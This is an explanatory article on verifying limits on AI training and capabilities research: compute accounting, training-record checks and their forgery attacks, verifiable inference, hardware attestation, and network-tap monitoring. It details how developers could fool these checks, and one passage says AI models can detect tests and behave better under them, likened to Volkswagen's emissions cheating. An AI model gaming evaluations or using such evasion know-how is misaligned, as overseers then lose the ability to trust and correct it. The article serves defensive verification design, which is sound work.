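The simplest way to cheat is to mislabel research. A team might describe work on a better training method as a safety evaluation, or a manager under pressure to stay below 20% might classify every doubtful job as something other than capabilities work. Dean and Larsen point out that this can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. The auditor's best defence is to ignore the label, read the code and datasets listed for the job, and follow the links to see what the results were used for. A classifier that counts doubtful jobs as capabilities work also removes much of the benefit of describing them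 vaguely.

A developer could instead move the work to compute that the auditor isn't watching. It might rent chips through another firm, have a partner run the experiments, or pay to use a rival's model for research. There is a lot of such compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five frontier developers together probably used less than half. Their combined share may grow substantially within a few years.

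To counter this, Dean and Larsen would have each report state that the company isn't using outside compute for such work. A company could still do so, but it would have to make a false statement rather than just leave the fact out. Auditors can also look for payments and for results with no matching job. Cloud companies may notice some evasion themselves. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers that split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation, and derive a way for cloud companies to detect this under realistic assumptions about what they can observe. But each provider sees only its own machines, so a developer that spread one project over four providers might escape detection unless the providers compared records.

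Compute that serves customers can also serve capabilities research, because the developer can train its next model on the text produced in answering them. The database therefore has a field for whether the text feeds into training, and Dean and Larsen count the traffic as capabilities work if it does, even if the developer paraphrases the text first. An auditor can search the training datasets for customer transcripts, but a simple search would miss paraphrased text, so the auditor also needs to trace where each dataset came from. If the developer isn't allowed to keep a customer's text, there is no transcript to search for, and the auditor has to confirm that the system deletes the text.

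A supposed customer could also be a friendly company doing research for the developer through an ordinary account. Auditors should therefore start with the accounts that use the most compute and find out who is behind them.

### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their design is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to attack it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and measuring the error rate would require real audits in which somebody tried to cheat.

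The size of the error depends on whether the 6% is a share of capabilities compute or of all compute. For the invented developer under its 20% limit, 6% of capabilities compute would be about 400,000 chip-hours every two weeks, the output of 1,200 chips. If it is 6% of all compute, the error would be about 2 million chip-hours, the output of 6,000 chips. It is safer to plan for the larger figure.

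If each of those 6,000 chips performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, together they perform 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second, or about 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year.

That is close to what a leading model now needs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It adds that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. A verifier who relied on those estimates would have underestimated what a small hidden fleet could do.

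The 6,000 chips would take about 16 months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the whole fleet could do it in 29 days. A developer ten times the size, with the same percentage error, would have 60,000 chips unaccounted for, and those chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about seven weeks.

The comparison has limits. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, says the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. But Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have needed more. The final run is also only part of the work, because researchers try many smaller experiments before they know what to train. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all of a project's compute for similar reasons. However,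 a cheat could run those experiments openly under another name and keep the hidden chips for the final run.

Whether an error of 6% of all compute is acceptable depends on the rule. Under a 20% limit on capabilities research, it could let the true share reach 26%, which is 30% more than the developer agreed to. That would still be a large cut from the 66% in Dean and Larsen's first example. The error would matter more under a 10% limit, where it could let the developer do 60% more than it agreed to. It may be too large for a limit on the size of a training run. If that limit were 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the hidden chips could exceed it in about eight months.

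The low figure also worries backslashN because some plans for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. As the compute needed to train such a model falls, more groups of chips become large enough, including some that nobody had planned to inspect.

Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve, since the same number of operations produces a better model. Kaplan discusses one possible supplement, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, and it does not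 reveal hidden chips. A developer could record this loss alongside its compute accounts with little extra effort.

### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce the harm it does and also help it finish more work. A critic can fairly say that a 20% limit on capabilities research means little if nobody can tell which research counts as capabilities research.

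Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use the compute outside it to make large gains in capabilities. They therefore put mixed work inside the limit.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, build a fuller definition on the same principle. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they don't worry about jobs that use very little compute. Experts need to agree on how the definition classifies a job, but not on how much the job speeds up AI. If auditors still found the definition too hard to apply, the company could lose the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. The simplest definition would count everything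 an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield think that would pass their tests, but they prefer to leave companies some compute for safety research and customers.

The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a way to avoid the judgement. A company would have to spend, say, 25% of its compute on safety research and publish all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check only that it had published them. A company would gain little by passing off capabilities work as safety research, because rivals could read the results, and outsiders would notice a flagrant case. The drawback is that any capabilities advance published this way would be available to everyone.

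Under a broad definition, a developer close to its limit may drop mixed safety projects first, because they use up the same allowance as work that earns more money. Casper and colleagues say compute accounting should avoid discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk.

The boundary also matters more once a limit is in force. In Dean and Larsen's example, counting all non-capabilities research as capabilities research raises the capabilities total from 66% to 70% without a limit, and from 20% to 31% after the cut. A developer could find out now how serious the problem is by having two teams independently classify the same two weeks of jobs. A 20% limit would be workable if the teams disagreed about 1% of the developer's compute, but if they disagreed about 8%, the definition would need more work before anyone signed an agreement that relied on it.

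## Checking that the training record matches the model

A model's weights are the result of a calculation, so checking how they were produced takes less judgment than deciding whether a job was capabilities research, which two teams can disagree about. If a developer keeps the code, the data and enough checkpoints, a verifier can repeat parts of the training run and see whether the results match.

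### Repeating random segments

Suppose the invented developer uses its whole fleet for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which takes 29 days. It saves a checkpoint about every four minutes, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. For each segment, it records the data in the order used, the code, the settings and the random seeds. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser state (running averages that help determine the size of the next adjustment) as well as the weights, or nobody could resume training from it exactly. The developer also commits to each checkpoint during the run, using hashes and roots as it does for its job log.

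After the run, the verifier picks a segment. It loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If they match, the recorded procedure produces the second checkpoint from the first.

Repeating everything would take another 29 days of the whole fleet, so the verifier samples. Call the share of false segments *f*. One random pick misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

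1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95), the same as for false log entries. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

The compute needed for the check depends on the total number of segments, even though that number doesn't appear in the formula. Repeating 300 segments out of 10,000 takes 3% of the original compute, or 21 hours of the fleet's time. With only 1,000 longer segments, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 of them, a quarter of the run. More frequent checkpoints reduce the compute needed but take more storage.

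### When random checks fail

The formula assumes that the developer can't predict the sample. If it can, it will do the honest work in the segments it expects the verifier to repeat and fake the rest. If the sample depends only on a hash of the developer's own commitments, the developer can change a salt, see which 300 segments come up, and try again. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of avoiding every false segment, so 20 attempts would be enough on average, and each takes little more than hashing. The verifier should choose the sample after the developer has committed, using random numbers the developer had no part in generating.

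Sampling also works badly when one false segment is enough to break the rule. If the developer used a banned dataset in one segment out of 10,000, a verifier who repeated 300 segments would have a 3% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500.

A developer may also need only one segment to break a size limit. It could save a checkpoint, train from it for another month without recording anything, and enter the result as the next checkpoint. Timestamped commitments make this harder. If an outsider receives a commitment every four minutes, the developer has to do the extra month of training on other chips while the declared run continues, then swap in the resulting weights. The swap would probably produce a sudden jump between two neighbouring checkpoints, and a verifier can search the whole record for jumps without retraining anything.

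*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the reasonable standard that a verification system should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter. Random checks can meet that standard for a rule about totals, because a larger violation generally means more false segments in the training record. Verifying a ban on a particular dataset requires other evidence, such as a search of the data itself.

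### Proof-of-learning

Checking a training run this way predates the current interest in slowing AI. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it partly to help a company show that a stolen model was its own. The company could produce checkpoints from the whole run, while the thief would have only the final weights. The method was also meant to let a company that hires outsiders for part of its training check that they did the work.

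A formal definition appears in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023). Write *W<sub>i</sub>* for the weights at checkpoint *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>* for the data used next, and *g* for the training procedure. The record is valid if, for every segment,

*d*(*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *g*(*W<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>i</sub>*)) ≤ ε

Here *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε, the tolerance, is the largest distance the verifier will accept. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much work as training, because a thief would have to reconstruct a path back from the final weights. In their analysis, running training in reverse takes no less effort than running it forwards.

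That argument would show that somebody did *at least* a certain amount of work, but checking a limit on training runs requires evidence that the developer did *no more* than a certain amount. The same record can provide that evidence only if the starting weights were random, because the recorded steps then include all of the model's training and the verifier can add them up. If the run started from an existing model, the earlier training also needs a record, which Jia and colleagues require. Even a perfect record leaves out abandoned experiments and the compute that went into any other model that generated training data for this one.

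### Why honest repeats differ

The tolerance is there because two honest runs of the same segment rarely give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

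An AI chip splits each large sum among many small processors. The order in which it combines their results affects rounding, and that order can change with the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version. Because each training step builds on the last, small rounding differences can grow. The problem is worse in some models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, called experts. When two experts are nearly tied for selection, a rounding difference can change which one handles the text, and the calculations then diverge sharply.

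Jia and colleagues found in experiments that their method could handle the variation caused by different hardware and software. A verifier could set the tolerance by repeating one segment several times on different machines and measuring how much the results differ. Software that fixes the order in which numbers are added can make repeats identical and remove the need for a tolerance, but it tends to be slower, and the developer has to adopt it before the training run begins.

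### How to fake a training record

A developer that has trained a model in a forbidden way can exploit the tolerance to forge a record of permitted training that ends at the same weights. It can draw a straight line from some random starting weights to the finished model's weights and save points along the line as checkpoints. If the line is 1,000 times as long as the tolerance, dividing it into 1,001 equal segments makes each one shorter than the tolerance. The developer then declares that each training step made only a minute adjustment. A verifier who repeats any segment ends up almost where it started, which is also close to the next false checkpoint, so the segment passes.

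The first published attack, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), appeared within months of Jia and colleagues' paper. The attacker made up the intermediate checkpoints, then slightly altered training examples until a step on them seemed to lead from each false checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which shares several authors with the original paper, found that a verifier could defeat the earlier attacks by adjusting its settings. It then presented new attacks that needed less computation and were harder to stop. One relied on very small updates, as in the straight-line example.

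Another attack exploited the verifier's predictable choice of segments. To save effort, Jia and colleagues had suggested that the verifier repeat the segments with the largest changes in weights, a sensible way to look for sudden jumps. A cheat could therefore include a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to check, and fake the rest. The 2022 paper concluded that nobody could prove any version of the method secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

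A tolerance also lets a developer deny having used particular data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* showed this on small image-recognition models. In the training record, its method replaces an example the developer wants to disown with other data that would have moved the weights by almost the same amount. The altered record passes the check. A developer could therefore break a rule against training on dangerous biological data, for example, and write the false record after a dispute has begun. A commitment made during the run would prevent later changes to the record, but not a substitution planned from the start.

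### Monitoring chips and proving the training data

Two proposals from 2023 tried to fix these weaknesses and adapt the method to regulation. In the first, by Yonadav Shavit, chips would store hashes of model weights. An inspector would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains each one. A hash with no matching record would suggest an undeclared run.

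The same formula applies, with chips in place of segments. If a secret run used 1,000 of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips and left a hash on each, an inspector who examined 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those hashes. So the proposal helps with completeness as well as accuracy, if the inspector knows about the chips and the developer can't interfere with what they store.

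The second proposal is a proof of training data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* as any method that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. They include a way for the developer to commit verifiably to its random seed before training. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights from the seed and see that they contain no earlier training. The commitment also prevents the developer from choosing a convenient order for the data afterwards.

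Their other main tool relies on the fact that a model temporarily predicts text it has just been trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. This advantage fades as training continues. If the record lists certain documents in segment 400, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should predict them unusually well. A false checkpoint made by straight-line interpolation would show no such improvement. The test needs only ordinary runs of the model, so it takes far less computation than retraining, and rounding differences matter much less.

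Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. This result is encouraging but covers only attacks that somebody had thought of. Their experiments included a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and a model with 400 billion would be over 3,000 times as large. The overfitting test is also better at exposing data the developer falsely claims to have used than at finding data it left out of the record, because to find omitted data the verifier has to know which documents to try.

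### Work on training records since 2023

Recording a run has become easier since then, as Liu and Sharma's system for hashing and replaying steps during training shows. Plans for protecting the developer's secrets during a check have also become more detailed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposed that a public trust license data to AI developers and check how they used it, expected developers to hesitate before revealing checkpoints. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the developer would enter a random subset of its committed records into a secure environment, which would repeat the work. This environment would be much like the jointly overseen data centre that Harack describes. For the invented developer, it would need enough chips to train a frontier model, at least during the roughly 21 hours that 300 segments require.

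Modern training also makes the task harder because models produce much of their own training data after pretraining. Developers let a model attempt problems and adjust its weights according to how well it did. The model often uses web pages or other programs that may have changed by the time of the check, so the developer has to save every attempt and score. The verifier then has to check both that the earlier checkpoint could have produced those attempts and that training on them leads to the next checkpoint.

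No one has yet shown the whole method working on a frontier model. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), lists assurance of training as a direction for future research. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab were working on cryptographic proofs of how much computation a training run used. Participants gave considerable attention to proving which model is running, because it seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

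### Showing which model produced an answer

Even a perfect training record doesn't show which model customers are using. An evaluator might spend a month testing one model while the developer serves another, perhaps a later version with weaker safeguards. Verifiable inference addresses this problem (inference means running a finished model to get an output). Verifiable inference would also help a verifier check the invented developer's 14-day rule.

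In the simplest version, the verifier reruns a logged request through the declared weights and compares the answer with the logged one. Rounding is a problem here too, since a small difference can change one word and every word after it. The workshop summary describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg, then at Harvard, that overcomes this problem.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations with each answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even across different types of chip. But the verifier needs the model's weights, so a developer would let very few people do the checking.

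A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proofs of this kind could become one of the tools for checking compliance with pacing rules.

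The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. Later it produces a proof that those weights generated a particular answer, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If an evaluator tested a model with the same commitment, a customer or regulator can confirm that the answer came from that model.

Anthropic tried the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Only about 17 billion of them are active for any one token, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the work of proving grows with the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of the other figures:

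| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds, without an AI chip |
| Chip time compared with running the model | about 72 times as much, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |

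Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of 1,024 tokens, and it reaches its top speeds by processing many requests together.

An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every answer, but a provider could prove a random sample. Because FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has replied, the provider could commit to all its requests and answers first. Proving one token in 1,000 would add about 7% to the chip time. If another model had secretly written 1% of the answers, proofs for 300 random answers would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At full length, those 300 proofs would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

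FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words, which weakens this plan considerably. An AI agent working on a software project uses far more than that. A provider could serve the approved model for short questions and another for long tasks, and no sample of provable requests would reveal the switch.

The code could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped write the system, so the team stated and proved its main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But as Pogorelec explains, the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and working code, and the team doesn't promise that all three agree. Somebody still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress".

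Even a flawless proof covers only the answer it came with. It doesn't show how the developer trained the weights, or what else the chips were doing. A developer that broke the 14-day rule could prove a thousand harmless answers and leave the forbidden ones out of its log.

### Checking inference only

Some researchers would start by verifying inference and leave training for later. If training were paused, inspectors would only have to confirm that the declared chips were running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let an agreement permit some training within set limits.

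Checking inference well enough to prevent secret training is also difficult. Chips that appear to be answering customers could be doing part of a training run and hiding the results in their answers, for instance in the choice between two equally good words. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds and argues that a system would have to reach at least one of them to slow training substantially:

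- account for more than 95% of the chips' computation with proofs of work or of memory use
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes
- recompute answers closely enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%

Its author knew of no prototype that had reached any of them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, likewise concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres, and better tools would let them switch these back on.

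### Volkswagen's emissions software

Checking that the tested cars were identical to the cars sold would not have exposed Volkswagen, because both had the same software. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, issued in September 2015, the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, for example, a car can drive on rollers for 20 minutes while nobody turns the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon disclosed that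 about 11 million worldwide had such software.

Volkswagen's test cars had the same software as its showroom cars, so a regulator comparing the two would have found a match. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads, and they published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

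AI models can also detect signs of a test, and in some cases their written reasoning has mentioned them. If a model behaves better when it detects these signs, FlashProve will still correctly confirm that the same weights produced both the good and the bad behaviour. The equivalent of a road test is to examine what the model did in real work, using tasks drawn at random from the developer's logs. Verifiable inference can help by showing that the transcripts are genuine.

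The developer could also recognise the evaluator's account and run the same weights with stricter instructions or filters for that account. The commitment would therefore have to cover the instructions and filters as well as the weights, and the evaluator would need some accounts that the developer can't identify.

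## Hardware that attests to what it ran

Attestation takes far less chip time than a FlashProve proof, because the chip only signs a statement about the software it has loaded. But the verifier has to trust the chip, the company that made it and whoever has physical control of it.

### How a chip signs a report

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer keeps one secret, and anyone can check the signature with the other, the public key. Attestation puts the secret key inside the chip:

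1. During manufacture, the maker stores a permanent secret in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the maker's signature on the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) before running it. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The chip hashes the software it loads. Each of these hashes is a measurement.
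4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. Because the number is new each time, the developer can't reuse an old report.
5. The verifier traces the signature back to the maker's certificate, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked it, and compares the measurements with the expected values.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes a chain of five certificates that leads back to a root certificate. The chip makes its signing key from its permanent secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key.

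An AI chip gets its jobs from a main processor, which has to attest separately. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the AI chip's report covers its firmware but doesn't directly check the driver, the program on the main processor that controls the chip. Intel explains in its documentation that trust in the AI chip depends on the main processor, and that even a verifier who checks locally must get the expected measurements and certificate status from Nvidia.

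### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where the machine's operator cannot read or change the software running there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists three properties: the hardware encrypts the software's memory, detects tampering with it, and attests to what the machine loaded at launch.

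Such an environment could let an evaluator run secret tests on a developer's secret weights without either side seeing the other's material. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Koen van der Veen of the nonprofit OpenMined has described technical approaches to this kind of audit.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists protected computing on three generations of AI chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. On Hopper's H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of output when running language models, and the loss shrank as the batches grew. Asad and Grunseid tested eight newer B200 chips by running the same jobs on the same machine with protection on and off:

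| Work on B200 chips | Loss from protection |
|---|---|
| Running models, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Running models, standard software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The losses came mainly from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands sent to them. The calculations themselves ran at almost full speed and used no extra energy. (Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.)

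At the measured rate, protection would add three or four days to the hypothetical developer's 29-day training run. The true figure could be higher, because the tests covered only one machine and the run uses 100,000 chips across many. The AViD summary also warns that protected computing typically isn't practical yet for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Nvidia has since extended protected computing across a full rack of 72 chips in its Vera Rubin system, which may ease that limit.

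### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a key certified by the maker signed a statement that one device had loaded software with a particular hash at a particular time. If all 100,000 chips on the developer's list send valid reports, the verifier still learns nothing about another 6,000 that appear only in purchase records. The reports also don't show how much work any chip did or where it was. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes ordinary attestation as evidence of what code is running, "but not 'where it is running'".

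The basic measurement also stops at launch. To cover later activity, some systems hash each file as software opens it and protect the list of hashes from the operating system. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes several such systems and notes that they all share a problem, which is that a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. If the code is public, the verifier can build it, compute the hash and read the code for traps. With secret code, the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running" and has to trust the developer about what the program does.

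Imamura proposes inspecting the code inside a trusted execution environment. One protected program turns the secret source code into the finished software, and another runs agreed checks on the same source code. Each signs a certificate containing the source code's hash, so a verifier can match the certificates and connect the finished software to the test results without seeing either version of the code. The inspection tools have to be public, because otherwise the verifier would have to trust another unknown program. So far, the prototype runs only a syntax check and a security scan on short programs.

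Even then, a developer could run many checks and show only the favourable results. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to specify in advance which checks they require.

Attestation could help check the invented developer's 14-day rule. Each chip could run a public program that hashes a model's weights when loading them and includes the hash in a signed report. The developer would add these reports to its tamper-evident log, and the verifier would search those from the first 14 days for the new model's hash. But the search would miss a slightly altered copy of the model, because its hash would be different. It would be safer to keep a list of approved models' hashes and have the developer explain any hash that isn't on it.

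The hardware would produce the same report whether an approved model was answering customers or designing the next training method. The verifier needs the job records to tell these uses apart.

### When the chip's owner is the suspect

In 2025 researchers published several attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat these protections. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, TEE.fail, worked against the latest protected environments from Intel and AMD and broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to Imamura, and an attacker who had extracted a signing key could forge reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes recovering the root secret of an older AMD server processor using software alone.

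*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic, and that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. Those guards help a bank that rents protected computers from a cloud company and worries about a dishonest technician. They help much less when someone is checking an AI developer that owns its data centre, because the developer employs the guards. It can take a server apart in private, steal the signing key, and use it to sign false reports that look the same as real ones.

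Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the protected machines, and considers cloud companies natural candidates. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a protocol in which the cloud company signs to confirm that a machine is in its data centre. A developer could therefore get stronger evidence from rented chips than from its own. However, some of the largest cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in AI developers, so a verifier should check whether the cloud company would profit if the developer cheated.

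Attestation is still useful when a domestic regulator checks a company. An engineer can't pass off stealing a key from a server as a mistake, as they could with mislabelling a job, and colleagues may notice the theft. In disputes between states, however, the AViD summary says that signed reports from hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a well-resourced government.

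### A design without mutually trusted chips

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants researchers to put much less effort into developing AI chips that rival states could both trust. Cankaya notes in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya proposes monitoring the cables around the chips and guarding the building instead.

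When one of the developer's chips answers a customer's question, the question and answer travel along an optical fibre, where a glass splitter copies the light to a network tap. The tap, which has fixed circuits and ideally no software, hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and lists what each part contained.

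Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer brings the matching traffic to an isolated room in the same data centre, so weights and customer data never leave the building. The room holds three small groups of computers. The developer trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the computation broke a rule. Results leave the room only if all three groups agree, and if nothing is wrong they contain little more than the hashes.

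The two sides also check each other's equipment. The developer gets a copy of whatever the tap sends and recomputes the hashes, to make sure the tap isn't leaking secrets. It then relays the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier gets a copy of the relayed signal, to make sure the developer hasn't changed it. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones with no computing logic, such as the splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

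Unlike attestation, this design can reveal undeclared work on the monitored chips, since such work would normally create traffic that the developer couldn't explain. A cheating developer might try to send the results out by radio or through the power lines, so Cankaya adds shielding, filters and jamming. These are meant to keep hidden communication below thousands of bits per second, since blocking it completely would be much harder.

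The verifier can also check for secret data by making a machine fill its memory with random numbers and then return some of them within a time limit. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of machines, and hours for their disks.

Each monitored group of chips that serve customers could contain a few hundred chips. With 400 chips per group, the hypothetical developer would have to tap and guard 250 groups. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The monitored group might have to include every chip in the run, or the taps would have to sample much faster links.

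Many of the components exist in some form, but Cankaya reports no prototype of the whole system:

| Component | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Companies already sell them, and the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt. Researchers have published a design that neither side would have to trust alone. |
| Filters for messages hidden in network traffic | A Rice University team built one on a programmable switch. Nobody has built one with fixed circuits. |
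| Exact repeats of a model's work | Cankaya demonstrated them on a model with 4 billion weights. |
| Memory checks | The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments. |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration told training from inference using readings such as power and temperature. |

Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp have begun measuring the power signatures of AI chips, according to the AViD summary. These readings are imprecise, which helps because they reveal fewer of the developer's secrets.

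Cankaya aims for a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Only a full prototype could show whether these goals are realistic.

A developer could begin by installing commercial taps and leaving room for a verifier's equipment in new buildings. It could also record the software versions and batch sizes needed to repeat a computation exactly. But until an outsider controls or inspects the taps, their hashes are only another log kept by the developer. The design also doesn't find hidden data centres, a problem that Cankaya called very important but left outside the paper's scope.

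### Hiding among false alarms

The design assumes that a cheating developer or state wants to stay hidden. The verifier needs to catch it only once, so it would have to escape every check. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain.

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure, and the cause may not be tampering. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray changing one bit in memory. In another case, a routine memory repair changed the measurements of some genuine Nvidia chips. Older drivers didn't recognise the change, so those chips could fail attestation.

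Readers commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued that a cheater could exploit false alarms by keeping its violations rare enough to blend in with them and waiting for the verifier to start ignoring the alarms.

If a verifier checks 1,000 pieces of work a day and 0.5% of the honest ones fail by accident, it will get about five false alarms a day. A developer that cheats in 0.1% of its work adds about one real alarm a day. Over 30 days the total would rise from about 150 to 180, an increase that chance alone would produce roughly one month in a hundred. The verifier would have good reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which alarms were real. It would also need to know the normal failure rate, which the developer could try to inflate from the start.

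Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn which errors are common, then agreeing on steps for investigating a failed check, each requiring more disclosure than the last. The critic replies that the false-alarm rate limits what any such procedure can achieve, whoever runs it.

How much this matters depends on the rule. When an AI inspector has to decide whether a job counts as capabilities research, honest mistakes will be common. Confirming that an approved model produced a logged answer takes much less judgement, and if rerunning the model can reproduce the answer exactly, an honest developer should seldom fail the check. The same critic accepted that exact reproduction was less of a burden for inference than they had thought, but still considered it much harder for training. An early system should therefore enforce a list of approved models before it tries to judge what people use them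 for.

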